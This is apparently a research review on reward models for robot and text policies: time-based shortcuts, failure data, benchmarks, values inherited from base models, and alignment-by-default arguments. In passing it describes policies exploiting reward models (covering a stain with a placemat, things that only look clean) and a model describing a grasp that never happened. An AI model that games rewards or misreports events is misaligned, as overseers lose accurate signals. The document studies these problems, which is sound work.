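Three different models fit the training labels perfectly: one that measures how much of the stain is gone, one that ignores the picture and outputs the frame's position in the video, and one that measures how far the cloth has moved. All three would still have zero error on any number of similar videos, so training on more of them can't single out the model the designer wants. On the failed attempt, the first model gives a final score of 0 and the other two give 1.

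Time labels can even favour a model that tracks only elapsed time over one that measures progress correctly. If an expert spends the first two frames fetching the cloth, the share of the stain removed might be 0, 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. A model that outputs these values has a total squared error of 0.29 against the labels, while the model that tracks only time has none.

The usual test of such models has the same weakness. Value-order correlation (VOC) measures how closely a model's scores follow the order of the frames in successful videos. The clock gets a perfect 1.00, while the accurate model gets 0.97 on the video with the fetched cloth. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, included a clock in its tests and found that it had a higher VOC than any real reward model.

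What a real model learns also depends on its design and pretraining. For example, ReWiND marks the position of only the first frame so that the network can't get the time from position markers, but the network could still rely on the cloth's movement.

One failed video with every frame labeled 0 would distinguish the candidates. On the robot's attempt, the clock would have a squared error of 2.2 and the stain measure would have a squared error of zero.

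### Three reward models against human rankings

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that good reward models for robots need recordings of bad behaviour. Their evidence comes from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites test robot policies. An evaluator writes an instruction, runs several policies from similar starting positions without knowing which is which, and gives each attempt a score from 0 to 100. The study used 723 tasks with two to six attempts each, and tested three reward models:

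- ReWiND, which they trained on expert demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings. The training loss is Σ (rₜ − t/T)² + (rₜ⁻)², where rₜ is the score for a frame of a real video and rₜ⁻ is the score for a frame of an artificially spoiled one.
- GVL, a method that shows a general vision-language model the frames in random order and asks for a score for each. The model here was GPT-5.
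- Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress. It also received a picture of the goal, taken from a successful attempt that the researchers then left out of the test.

They added up each model's scores over an attempt and counted how often the totals ranked two attempts in the same order as the human scores did. Guessing would be right half the time. The three models were right in 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects to a new position and for pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard.

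The models also gave high scores to videos with visible mistakes. In one video, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another, nuts spilled outside the plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

The decline across task types is less certain than the overall error, because there were 427 pick-and-place tasks but only 47 with tools and 30 with pouring. Policies may also succeed less often at the harder tasks, so that more of the comparisons are between two failures, which are harder to rank. Adding up the scores could also affect the rankings. A clock's total is 3 for a five-frame video and 5.5 for a ten-frame one, so if attempts differ in length, a slow failure can score higher than a quick success.

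### What happens when the model sees failures

Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt, without retraining it. They compared three versions:

1. The first used text only. A language model condensed the evaluators' comments into short descriptions, such as that the robot grasps the right object but doesn't release it. This brought little or no improvement.
2. The second added frames from real failures of each kind. Accuracy rose by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick-and-place and pushing, where failures are easy to see, but the examples did not help with tools.
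3. The third added a score for every moment of a failed attempt. Accuracy rose by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one video the robot dropped a wiper, and GVL's score fell sharply at that moment only with these scored examples.

Nobody had labelled the failures moment by moment, so the researchers had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times. They kept a set of scores in which the human-preferred attempt had the higher total, and used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. One human judgement per pair was enough to select a detailed label, but it didn't guarantee that the scores fell at the right moment.

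The examples came from the same tasks the researchers used for testing, so the experiment shows that a model can use information about how a known task goes wrong, but not that failures on some tasks improve judgement on others. The researchers also didn't train a policy on the improved scores.

### Manufacturing the missing failures

Collecting real failures takes robot time and can damage equipment, so developers often create artificial failures from videos of successes. Each of the three usual methods keeps the reward model from learning some wrong rules but not others.

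**Rewinding** plays part of a video backwards and gives the reversed frames falling scores. A model that only tracks elapsed time gets these frames wrong because its scores keep rising. But rewound videos can show impossible events, such as a stain reappearing beneath a cloth. A model can therefore learn to recognise backward motion and still miss real setbacks that happen forwards in time, such as a dropped jar.

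**Clipping** cuts a successful video short and labels it as partial progress. If a wiping video stops halfway, a model that only tracks position within the clip wrongly gives 1.0 at the end. But a model that counts seconds or measures the cloth's movement still fits the labels, because a clip with less wiping also has more of the stain left.

**Changing the instruction** keeps the video but pairs it with a different task. The wiping video gets a low score for "water the plant", so the model has to use the instruction. But it can do this by matching only the general kind of activity, so a robot that waves a cloth over a stain without cleaning it could still get a high score for wiping.

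None of the three produces a forward video of a robot wiping for the full time without removing the stain. Simulators and video models can generate failures closer to this one, but Liang and colleagues warn that a reward model may then learn to detect the generator's artefacts rather than the failure.

### How developers trained RoboReward and Robometer

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used both clipping and changed instructions. They wanted a model that watches a whole attempt and grades the final state from 1 (no progress towards the goal) to 5 (everything the instruction requires). They chose five grades after finding that policies in three simulated tasks improved faster with a learned progress score than with a learned yes-or-no score.

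The successful videos came from Open X-Embodiment, with at most 1,200 from any one of its datasets, and all received a 5. Changing the instructions took four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini described the objects in the video, what the robot did and how the scene ended.
2. It then planned tasks for which the same video would deserve a 1, 2, 3 or 4.
3. A smaller language model, Qwen3, wrote each of these tasks as a command.
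4. GPT-5 mini checked the commands and grades, and rejected sets that were inconsistent.

A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for instance, might get partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for "clean the pot on the stove". The researchers also added RoboArena recordings, which contain real failures scored by humans. They fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on the resulting 45,072 examples.

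Robometer relies more on comparisons between recordings. According to Liang and colleagues, its training set has more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms, including failed and mediocre attempts. One network outputs a progress score for each frame, a judgement of whether the task is complete, and the probability that one recording is better than another. The progress labels are based on elapsed time, while the other two outputs are trained on recorded outcomes and automatically generated preferences.

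Comparisons are useful because it's easy to tell that a successful attempt is better than a failed one, even when it's hard to say how much progress the failed one had made after three seconds. But a preference doesn't specify which moment made the difference, so the per-frame score can still mostly track elapsed time even if the comparison is correct.

### RoboReward's results, and what the artificial failures added

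Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 videos, measuring each model's error as the average distance between its grade and the correct one. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, followed closely by GPT-5 mini. The comparison also included the model that RoboReward 8B started from and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics. The other models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Error, all videos | Error, RoboArena videos |
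|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (before fine-tuning) | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The overall figure may partly reflect how the test was built. Outside RoboArena, the test failures came from the same clipping and rewriting process as those in the training data. GPT-5 mini helped generate and check their grades. People then reviewed every test example, but they could see GPT-5 mini's explanation. This may favour both GPT-5 mini and models that learned from its grades. On the RoboArena videos, where the failures are real, fine-tuning reduced the error by 0.079, compared with 0.227 overall.

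An experiment with the 4B model isolates the effect of the artificial failures. The overall error was 1.450 without them, 1.075 with changed instructions only, and 0.845 with both changed instructions and clipping. On RoboArena, the three errors were nearly the same, at 0.797, 0.813 and 0.806 respectively.

Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which come from a single type of robot, are too narrow to prepare a model for other robots and scenes. This is plausible, but the results also fit the explanation that training on artificial failures mainly improves performance on artificial failures. A test on real failures from robots other than RoboArena's would help decide between these explanations.

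The best evidence for RoboReward comes from training a real robot arm on two tasks it had not seen. Each figure in the table is based on 20 trials. The human reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

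Gemini Robotics-ER gave full marks to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. When the researchers asked it to describe the failed attempt, its description included a firm grasp and a pull that never happened. The model seems to have filled in what usually happens in such attempts.

In their simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. The story-writing judges described earlier showed no such pattern. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues compared checkpoints from a single model's training, which probably differed more in general quality than in the kind of mistakes they made. A type of failure can also become more common without this being visible in the success rate, as happened when RoboReward-8B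 served as the reward for opening the middle drawer.

### Real attempts in which progress stops or reverses

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from videos in which time and progress come apart. It has 1,117 videos of trained policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot, with all the failures and retries left in. Annotators marked when the robot completed or undid each part of a task, and a program turned these marks into a progress score that can fall. Four sets of videos cover particular problems:

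- In the first, the robot makes the right motion without the right effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip.
- In the second, it handles an object competently but chooses the wrong object, destination or order.
- In the third, it achieves something and later loses it, as when it shelves a book and then knocks over the shelf.
- In the fourth, the camera doesn't show the part of the scene that decides the outcome.

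The researchers tested 27 evaluators, a mix of specialised reward models and general-purpose models. For each one-second step in which true progress changed, they checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the right direction. Progress rose in 90.2% of these 17,381 steps and fell in the other 1,702. The table gives results for some of the evaluators, each using a single camera. The two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, received all the frames of a video in order.

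| Evaluator | Correlation with time (VOC) | Rises detected | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 100% | 0% | none predicted |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 26% | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.832 | 87% | 26% | 18% |
| Flora-Rewarder 27B | 0.915 | 75% | 47% | 17% |
| VLAC-Cut 30B | 0.695 | 92% | 27% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 85% | 24% | 70% |
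| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 60% | 24% | 74% |

RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to register most changes, and the benchmark counts an unchanged score as a miss. The other specialised models in the table predicted many falls that did not happen. The general-purpose models made fewer of these errors but missed about three-quarters of the real falls. On a measure that gives rises and falls equal weight, always answering "rising" scored higher than 9 of the 18 specialised models tested with one camera.

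The labels may explain part of this poor result. The program gives the robot some credit during an attempt and takes it back if the attempt fails, which accounts for about half of the falls. An evaluator that never gave credit for the attempt would have none to take back, so it would be marked wrong even though its judgement is defensible.

Falls with a clear physical cause are more informative. General-purpose models noticed drops and failed releases much more often than their overall rate of predicting falls would suggest. They did much worse on the 54 falls that followed a placement at the wrong destination, detecting at most 6% when given whole videos and between 4% and 35% when comparing neighbouring frames. No specialised model detected more than half of these falls. Unlike a dropped object, a neat placement in the wrong basket looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction.

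Robometer detected 55% of the cases where a robot lost something it had already achieved, VLAC-Cut detected 15% and RoboReward detected none. All 66 cases came from only seven attempts, so the ranking could easily change with more recordings.

### Good final scores, poor moment-by-moment scores

The same evaluators did much better at judging whole attempts. When Liang and colleagues kept the 10% of attempts with the highest final scores from each evaluator, full successes made up 100% of the selection for Robometer, 93% for RoboReward and 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 47% for a random selection. Robometer and GPT-6.1 Sol also rarely gave failed attempts as much credit as a typical success. They did so for 9% and 6% of the 34 failures in the first two sets, while VLAC-Cut did so for half.

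A developer could therefore use Robometer to choose good recordings for a training set. Selecting the top tenth only requires that some successes score higher than the failures, many of which probably end with little accomplished. Using the scores as a reward at every step is more demanding, because the policy can gain from any movement that raises the score, even if it doesn't help complete the task.

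The moment-by-moment scores often followed apparent rather than true progress. Liang and colleagues looked at 131 attempts that ended incomplete or suffered setbacks. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores correlated better with elapsed time than with true progress in most of these attempts, including 75% of them for Robometer. The two correlations usually differed only slightly, with a median difference of at most 0.05, so the evaluators were not simply tracking elapsed time.

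In one video, a robot makes the motion of watering a plant, but no water reaches it, and the can later tips over. Claude Opus 5.5 and five other evaluators kept or raised their scores after the failed watering.

Hiding the decisive part of the scene lowered performance for 24 of 26 evaluators, and none of them could indicate that the view was insufficient. On 22 views that showed nothing relevant, six of the seven general-purpose models predicted progress in 55% to 99% of steps when comparing two frames. The prompt allowed only "up" or "down" as answers, which partly explains these predictions. When the models received the whole video and could leave their score unchanged, they mostly did, which seems the right response. Extra cameras helped several models that had separate inputs for them.

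### More data or different data

The clock example is a strong argument against simply collecting more successes. Larger networks don't obviously help either. Where Liang and colleagues tested two sizes of the same model, the larger did about as well as the smaller.

Recordings of failures are more useful, but how useful depends on which failures they show. VLAC-Cut was trained on robot videos with annotated failures, setbacks and recoveries. It had the best balance of detected falls and false alarms among specialised single-camera models, but it missed most cases where something achieved was then lost, and it often gave failed attempts full credit. Robometer's million recordings also include failures, and it still confuses one drawer with another.

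One objection is that general vision-language models have already been trained on many examples of accidents from the internet. The benchmark partly supports this, since the best general-purpose models had a better balance on falls than any specialised model. Tian and colleagues reply that such pretraining data rarely show which robot behaviour people would reject, or how strongly. The difficulty with wrong destinations supports their reply, because a misplaced object is a failure only relative to a particular instruction.

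Another objection is that the models lack information about force, touch and sound, so no amount of video would be enough. Tian and colleagues answer that people judge these attempts well without such information. This reply is convincing when a lid visibly hits a bowl, but less convincing when a screw is slightly loose. The gains from extra cameras also show that missing information causes some errors.

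A developer who trains a reward model on successes and has it report when it is uncertain still needs failures to check whether its confidence is justified, because the rate of false positives depends on how the model scores failures. Tian and colleagues suggest an easier way to get them, which is to keep the failures that robots already produce during testing and everyday use instead of discarding them.

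Even well-chosen failure videos only rule out the mistakes they contain. If the owner of the wiping robot adds videos in which the cloth moves but the stain remains, rewards based on elapsed time or cloth movement no longer fit the data. A model that checks whether any stain is visible still fits, but it would also give full reward for covering the stain with a placemat.

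## Values a reward model keeps from its base language model

Text reward models also learn from a limited set of examples, usually pairs of answers with the better one marked. Many scoring rules can fit the same examples. A text reward model starts out as a language model, and several recent studies suggest that the choice of language model affects which rule the reward model learns.

### From a language model to a score

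A language model turns a text into a long vector, called the hidden state, and its last layer uses this vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, a developer replaces the last layer with a much smaller one that outputs a single number. *BiasReducer* (2026) gives the formula for the usual design:

r(x,y) = w · h(x,y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The developer then fits the model to the comparisons, using the same assumption about people's preferences as DPO, known as the Bradley-Terry model. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual verdict:

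L = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

If the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the model gives the verdict a 73% probability and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting w and, usually, the language model's weights too.

The verdicts sometimes come from a language model instead of people. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two collections of comparisons, and GPT-4o had judged all 270,000 pairs in one of them.

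The loss depends only on the pairs in the data, so the hidden state strongly influences how the model scores everything else. Suppose one number in the hidden state tends to be high for good answers, and training gives it a weight of 2. If that number is 0.9 for "Freedom" and 0.6 for "Love", they score 1.8 and 1.2, even if neither word appeared in any comparison. A reward model built on a language model with the two values reversed would rank "Love" higher. This is one way a preference could carry over, but researchers have not established the actual mechanism.

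### "Freedom" and "Love"

A reward model can score any answer, so researchers can test every possible one-token answer to a question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, called exhaustive token search, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They scored tokens as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", using about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

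Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this difference was systematic. They took ten leading public reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, and wrote 54 versions of the question with small changes in wording. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. For the answers, they used nouns from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. It contains words for agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("friends", "family").

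When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. Familiarity alone doesn't explain this reversal, because a model that simply gave higher scores to familiar words would favour the same words in both cases.

The average ranks differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43). If the ranks were normally distributed, a random rank from the favoured group would beat one from the other group about 61% of the time. The difference between the model families is relative, because both averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens for the best thing. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged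 3.7 and 2.3.

A second dictionary covers five moral concepts. When ranking words as the best thing, Llama-based models placed words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models placed words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the models ranked words as the worst thing, the difference clearly reversed only for care. It kept the same direction for authority, loyalty and sanctity, so for these concepts it may reflect which words the models generally score highly more than which values they favour.

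Ten models are a small sample. Three of the four Gemma-based models also have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the base model from the effect of size.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues next compared the probabilities that the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assign to 82 of the nouns as answers. The same pattern appeared both in the instruction-tuned versions, which developers normally use to build reward models, and in the versions with pretraining only. The difference therefore existed before any training on instructions or preferences.

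They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward, using the log-ratio described earlier, log(q/p), where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. The raw log-ratio is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce. If p is 10⁻¹² and q is 10⁻⁸, the log-ratio is 9.2, although the token has no practical effect on either model's output. They therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

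weighted log-ratio = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

For the rare token, this gives about 0.00000005. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 has a much smaller raw log-ratio of 1.6, but a weighted log-ratio of 0.48.

To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". They tested which of eight measures could recover these words by comparing the copy with the original. The weighted log-ratio placed all ten at the top. One other measure did equally well, but swapping the two models gives it a different ranking, while the weighted log-ratio's ranking only reverses.

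On the original question, "Freedom" had the highest weighted log-ratio among 85,517 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39. The lowest was a mark for bold text, so the measure picks up differences in formatting as well as in values. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama models with three Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

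This evidence links the reward models' preferences to their base models, but it can't show what in pretraining caused them. The two families differ in architecture and vocabulary as well as training data, and companies rarely disclose what that data contains.

### Training on the same comparisons

The ten public models also differed in how their developers had trained them. Christian and colleagues removed this difference by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and repeated the token search.

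During training on about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, and then stayed roughly constant. The two models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

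They also varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection, Unified Feedback. The choice of collection made little difference, but more data reduced the gap. About 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to mitigate it.

That figure may not apply to other base models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Training on Skywork did not narrow its gap with the others and may have widened it, and the gap remained after 106,000 comparisons.

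Two reward models from another group, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed strongly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, both were GRMs, whose training is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and could also preserve its values. The models in the original "Love" and "Freedom" example were GRMs too, so that example may be more extreme than usual.

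The researchers' training method may have had a milder effect of the same kind. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might close the gap with fewer comparisons, but the experiments did not test this. They also covered only models of 2 and 3 billion parameters and tracked only agency and communion. Even if 100,000 comparisons are enough for those two values, others could need more.

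### From one word to a policy's behaviour

Whether a reward model favours agency or communion would matter more in everyday advice than in one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, which few people ask for. If someone's flatmate never wipes the kitchen table, one answer might suggest agreeing on a rota together, and another might suggest eating somewhere else. Both could be good advice, but a reward model that scores one kind slightly higher would push a policy towards it across thousands of such questions.

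The evidence for longer answers is preliminary. Christian and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, and these showed the same qualitative patterns as single tokens. But the search selects for extreme scores, and ordinary answers to ordinary questions may differ much less.

How closely a trained policy follows its reward model is also uncertain. Suppose a policy initially answers "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 40%. If training reaches the KL-penalised optimum at a temperature of 1, a reward model that scores "Freedom" one point higher raises the share of "Freedom" answers to 64%, while one that scores "Love" one point higher lowers it to 20%. The result depends on both the reward model's preference and the policy's starting point, which also comes from a base model.

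In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of the model a policy is trained from. They had models choose among eight replies in situations such as a friend asking about a cake that deserves one star. From these choices they estimated how much weight a model put on being informative, being kind, and appearing to have a particular balance of the two. They trained policies from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two feedback datasets, using either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model.

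The Qwen policies put more weight on being informative than the Llama policies did, whichever feedback or training method the researchers used. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two groups of policies did not converge. Training on feedback that emphasises truthfulness raised this weight for both groups. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same reward model, so the remaining difference between the groups must come from the policies' own base models. Neither Murthy and colleagues nor Christian and colleagues tested the reward model's influence directly by training one policy twice, with two reward models that differ only in their base.

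Malik and colleagues varied the reward model's base, but measured skills such as mathematics and factual knowledge, not values. They trained one policy, a version of Llama 3.1 8B called Tulu 3, with 17 reward models. Decent reward models built on Tulu 3 raised the policy's average score from 54.1 to around 60, even though their accuracy varied widely. Those built on Meta's instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B often did not improve the policy, despite being among the most accurate.

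They therefore recommend building the reward model from the same line of models as the policy. This seems sensible for skills, but it could make inherited values harder to correct. If the policy and reward model both favour "Freedom" because of their shared base, the reward will strengthen that preference.

### Bias and error

In these experiments, a bias is a systematic difference between reward models with different bases, while an error is a departure from what the raters wanted. The token search measures bias without using raters' judgments. If most raters would choose "Love" over "Freedom", a reward model that ranks "Freedom" higher makes an error. If raters are evenly divided, the two words should score the same, so a reward model that favors "Love" and one that favors "Freedom" are both wrong. When two reward models differ, at least one of them therefore departs from what the raters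 wanted, but the token search doesn't show which.

When trained on the same comparisons, the Gemma-based and Llama-based models moved towards each other, so the comparisons probably favoured a balance somewhere between their starting points. If so, the two base models started with errors in different directions. The Qwen-based model did not move this way, perhaps because the comparisons contain little information about these values.

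Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 language models on the same small set of comparisons. They measured how often each reward model preferred the better of two answers on the benchmark RewardBench. Replacing a Llama base with the best alternative of similar size improved this score by 3% to 14%.

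No base model was best at every task. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from different base models on the same comparisons. The one built on Qwen 2.5 7B picked the correct answer to 71.6% of mathematics problems, compared with 61.7% for the one built on Llama 3.1 8B. On safety questions, the Llama-based model scored 89.6% and the Qwen-based model 79.8%. Qwen models are good at mathematics, so the reward model seems to inherit its base model's abilities as well as its preferences.

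Comparing base models can't reveal an error they all share. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven reward models 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted their scores for the possible answers into distributions of opinions, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The overall match depended mainly on the reward model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst match was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The distributions were closest to the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education.

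The agreement might come from similar pretraining data, similar comparisons, or the method itself. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, its distribution is nearly flat, so it will best match the groups whose opinions are most evenly spread. Elle also tried to steer the scores towards particular groups with prompts, but found no evidence that this removed the models' biases.

Christian and colleagues' 2025 paper reports two more patterns across its ten reward models. The models overvalued frequent tokens, as would be expected if their scores still partly reflected how common a token is. They also gave low scores to words for some groups, including Black people and Jews. The paper suggests this could be a side effect of training models to be harmless, perhaps because such words often appear in offensive answers that raters reject. If so, this error comes from the preference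 comparisons, and using a different base model would not remove it.

### Changing the pretraining data

If some of these values come from pretraining, developers could try to change them at that stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four versions of a language model whose pretraining text differed in how it discussed AI. All four were then trained further on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons, including many about safety. After this training, the models whose pretraining data contained positive discussion of AI were still better aligned than the baselines. Christian and colleagues also cite studies in which filtering harmful material from the pretraining data made models more resistant to attacks.

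These results on language model behavior make it plausible that filtering or rebalancing the data would also change a reward model's values. To test this, researchers would have to build reward models from the altered language models and train them on the same comparisons. Agency and communion would be harder to filter than harmful material, because words like "family" and "success" appear in all kinds of text.

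Ahrabian and colleagues provide indirect evidence that pretraining data affects reward models. They estimated what each language model had learned from using the probabilities it assigned to a million documents, including computer code, books, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. Adding these estimates to a formula that predicts a reward model's accuracy reduced the average prediction error from 3.2% to 1.7%. However, a model may assign high probability to a document because it is a good model in general, even if its training data contained nothing similar. The analysis also covers only the reward models' accuracy, not their values.

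Correcting the finished reward model takes fewer resources. *BiasReducer* changes only the weights w in the last layer, so that features such as length, confidence and flattery have less influence on the score. In principle, the same approach could reduce a preference for agency or communion. But the developer has to list the features in advance, and would also have to decide how much "Freedom" and "Love" should affect the score.

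## Whether a model that knows what people want can supply the reward

A reward model keeps some of its base model's preferences, such as a leaning towards "Freedom" or "Love". It presumably also keeps much of what the base model learned about people, and optimists see this as the main reason to take a reward from a pretrained model. Their argument has three premises:

1. Pretraining on text, images and video made by people gives a model an accurate concept of what people want.
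2. A designer can pick out this concept with a prompt or a small amount of data.
3. A reward based on the concept is good enough to train an agent on.

If all three are true, the owner of the wiping robot only has to ask for a clean table. The model already has the information that she also cares about the floor and the glasses, and that putting a placemat over the crumbs doesn't count as cleaning.

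### Two versions of the argument

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) makes a theoretical case for the first premise. He argues that a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values in some form, but nobody could point to the part that represents those values. A molecular simulation of a forest has the same problem with the concept "tree". But image networks trained without labels often have a single unit, or a simple combination of units, that responds to trees.

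Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of the information about something that is relevant far away from it. Knowing that something is a tree lets you infer a lot about trees elsewhere, while knowing the exact pattern of its bark adds almost nothing. Networks can't track every molecule, so they have to use such summaries, and different networks should arrive at similar ones. He expects "human" to be a natural abstraction too, with values as a property of humans, much as branching patterns are a property of trees.

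Next, a developer trains a second model on human feedback and gives it access to the first, as happens when a reward model is built from a language model. The feedback is only a proxy for what people want. But if it is noisy, the concept of human values that the first model already has may fit the feedback about as well as an exact model of how the raters behave, and may be easier to find. The second model would then learn to use that concept to predict the feedback. For this to work, the data must be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal the details of the rating process. Wentworth says that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

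He gives a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values. If they do, he gives a 10–20% chance that this path leads to an aligned system. He puts the overall chance at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He therefore thinks the argument probably fails, most likely at a step after the first premise.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) is more confident, and argues from the behaviour of GPT-4. Barnett addresses researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that it is hard to tell a powerful AI what to aim for. He separates three things:

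- An AI understands human values if it can use them in its predictions, even if it never reveals them.
- A developer has solved value identification if they have a function they can call to find out how good any outcome is.
- An AI cares about human values if it acts to promote them.

Barnett thinks GPT-4 is probably on the way to an adequate solution to value identification, where adequate means "about as good as humans", because it answers ethical questions sensibly and usually does what people mean. He expects a later model that also takes in images to be usable as a judge. Developers could ask it whether an outcome is good and use its answers as the value function. He doesn't think the problem is completely solved, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

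### What people say and what is good for them

The training data record what people write and film. A model that predicts these data well may have a concept of what people value, but it will also have concepts of what they say they value, what they approve of in public, and what particular groups say. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Chris Leong argues that if the feedback is based on what people say, these other concepts will fit it better than the concept of what people value. There are also many of them, so one of them is more likely to fit best. Wentworth replies that this is why he expects the approach to fail even if natural abstractions exist.

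For example, suppose people rate how clean kitchen tables are from photographs. The concept "looks clean in a photograph" predicts their ratings at least as well as "is clean", and it does better when a table has a sticky patch that the photograph doesn't show.

In another reply, Wentworth said he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other humans, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about values themselves. The preferences that reward models keep from their base models somewhat support this doubt.

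People also value many things that their behaviour never reveals, so an AI has to predict most of what they care about from a small sample. Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He is hopeful because he thinks human values have a generative structure that makes such predictions possible.

Even if a model could accurately predict what people want, someone would still have to decide whose preferences to use. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, raise the case of sociopaths and sadists, whose preferences few people would want an AI to promote. Decent people can also want things that are bad for them.

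Barnett replies that the original standard was an ordinary person's judgment. He cites an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, about someone who wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building. The wish leaves out that she should be alive and unhurt. Yudkowsky says the wish is missing everything needed to reproduce the judgments "you would make", which Barnett reads as the judgments of a normal person, not an idealised one.

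This standard seems right for the kitchen, where the owner decides what counts as clean and only needs to see the table properly to judge it. It is less convincing for questions on which people disagree or would change their minds after more thought. Experiments can measure how well a model predicts people's judgments, but whether a reward should follow those judgments is a conceptual question that such measurements can't answer.

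### Values about things nobody observes

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth describes a difficulty with the second premise. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little news coverage. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without a genocide. In other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

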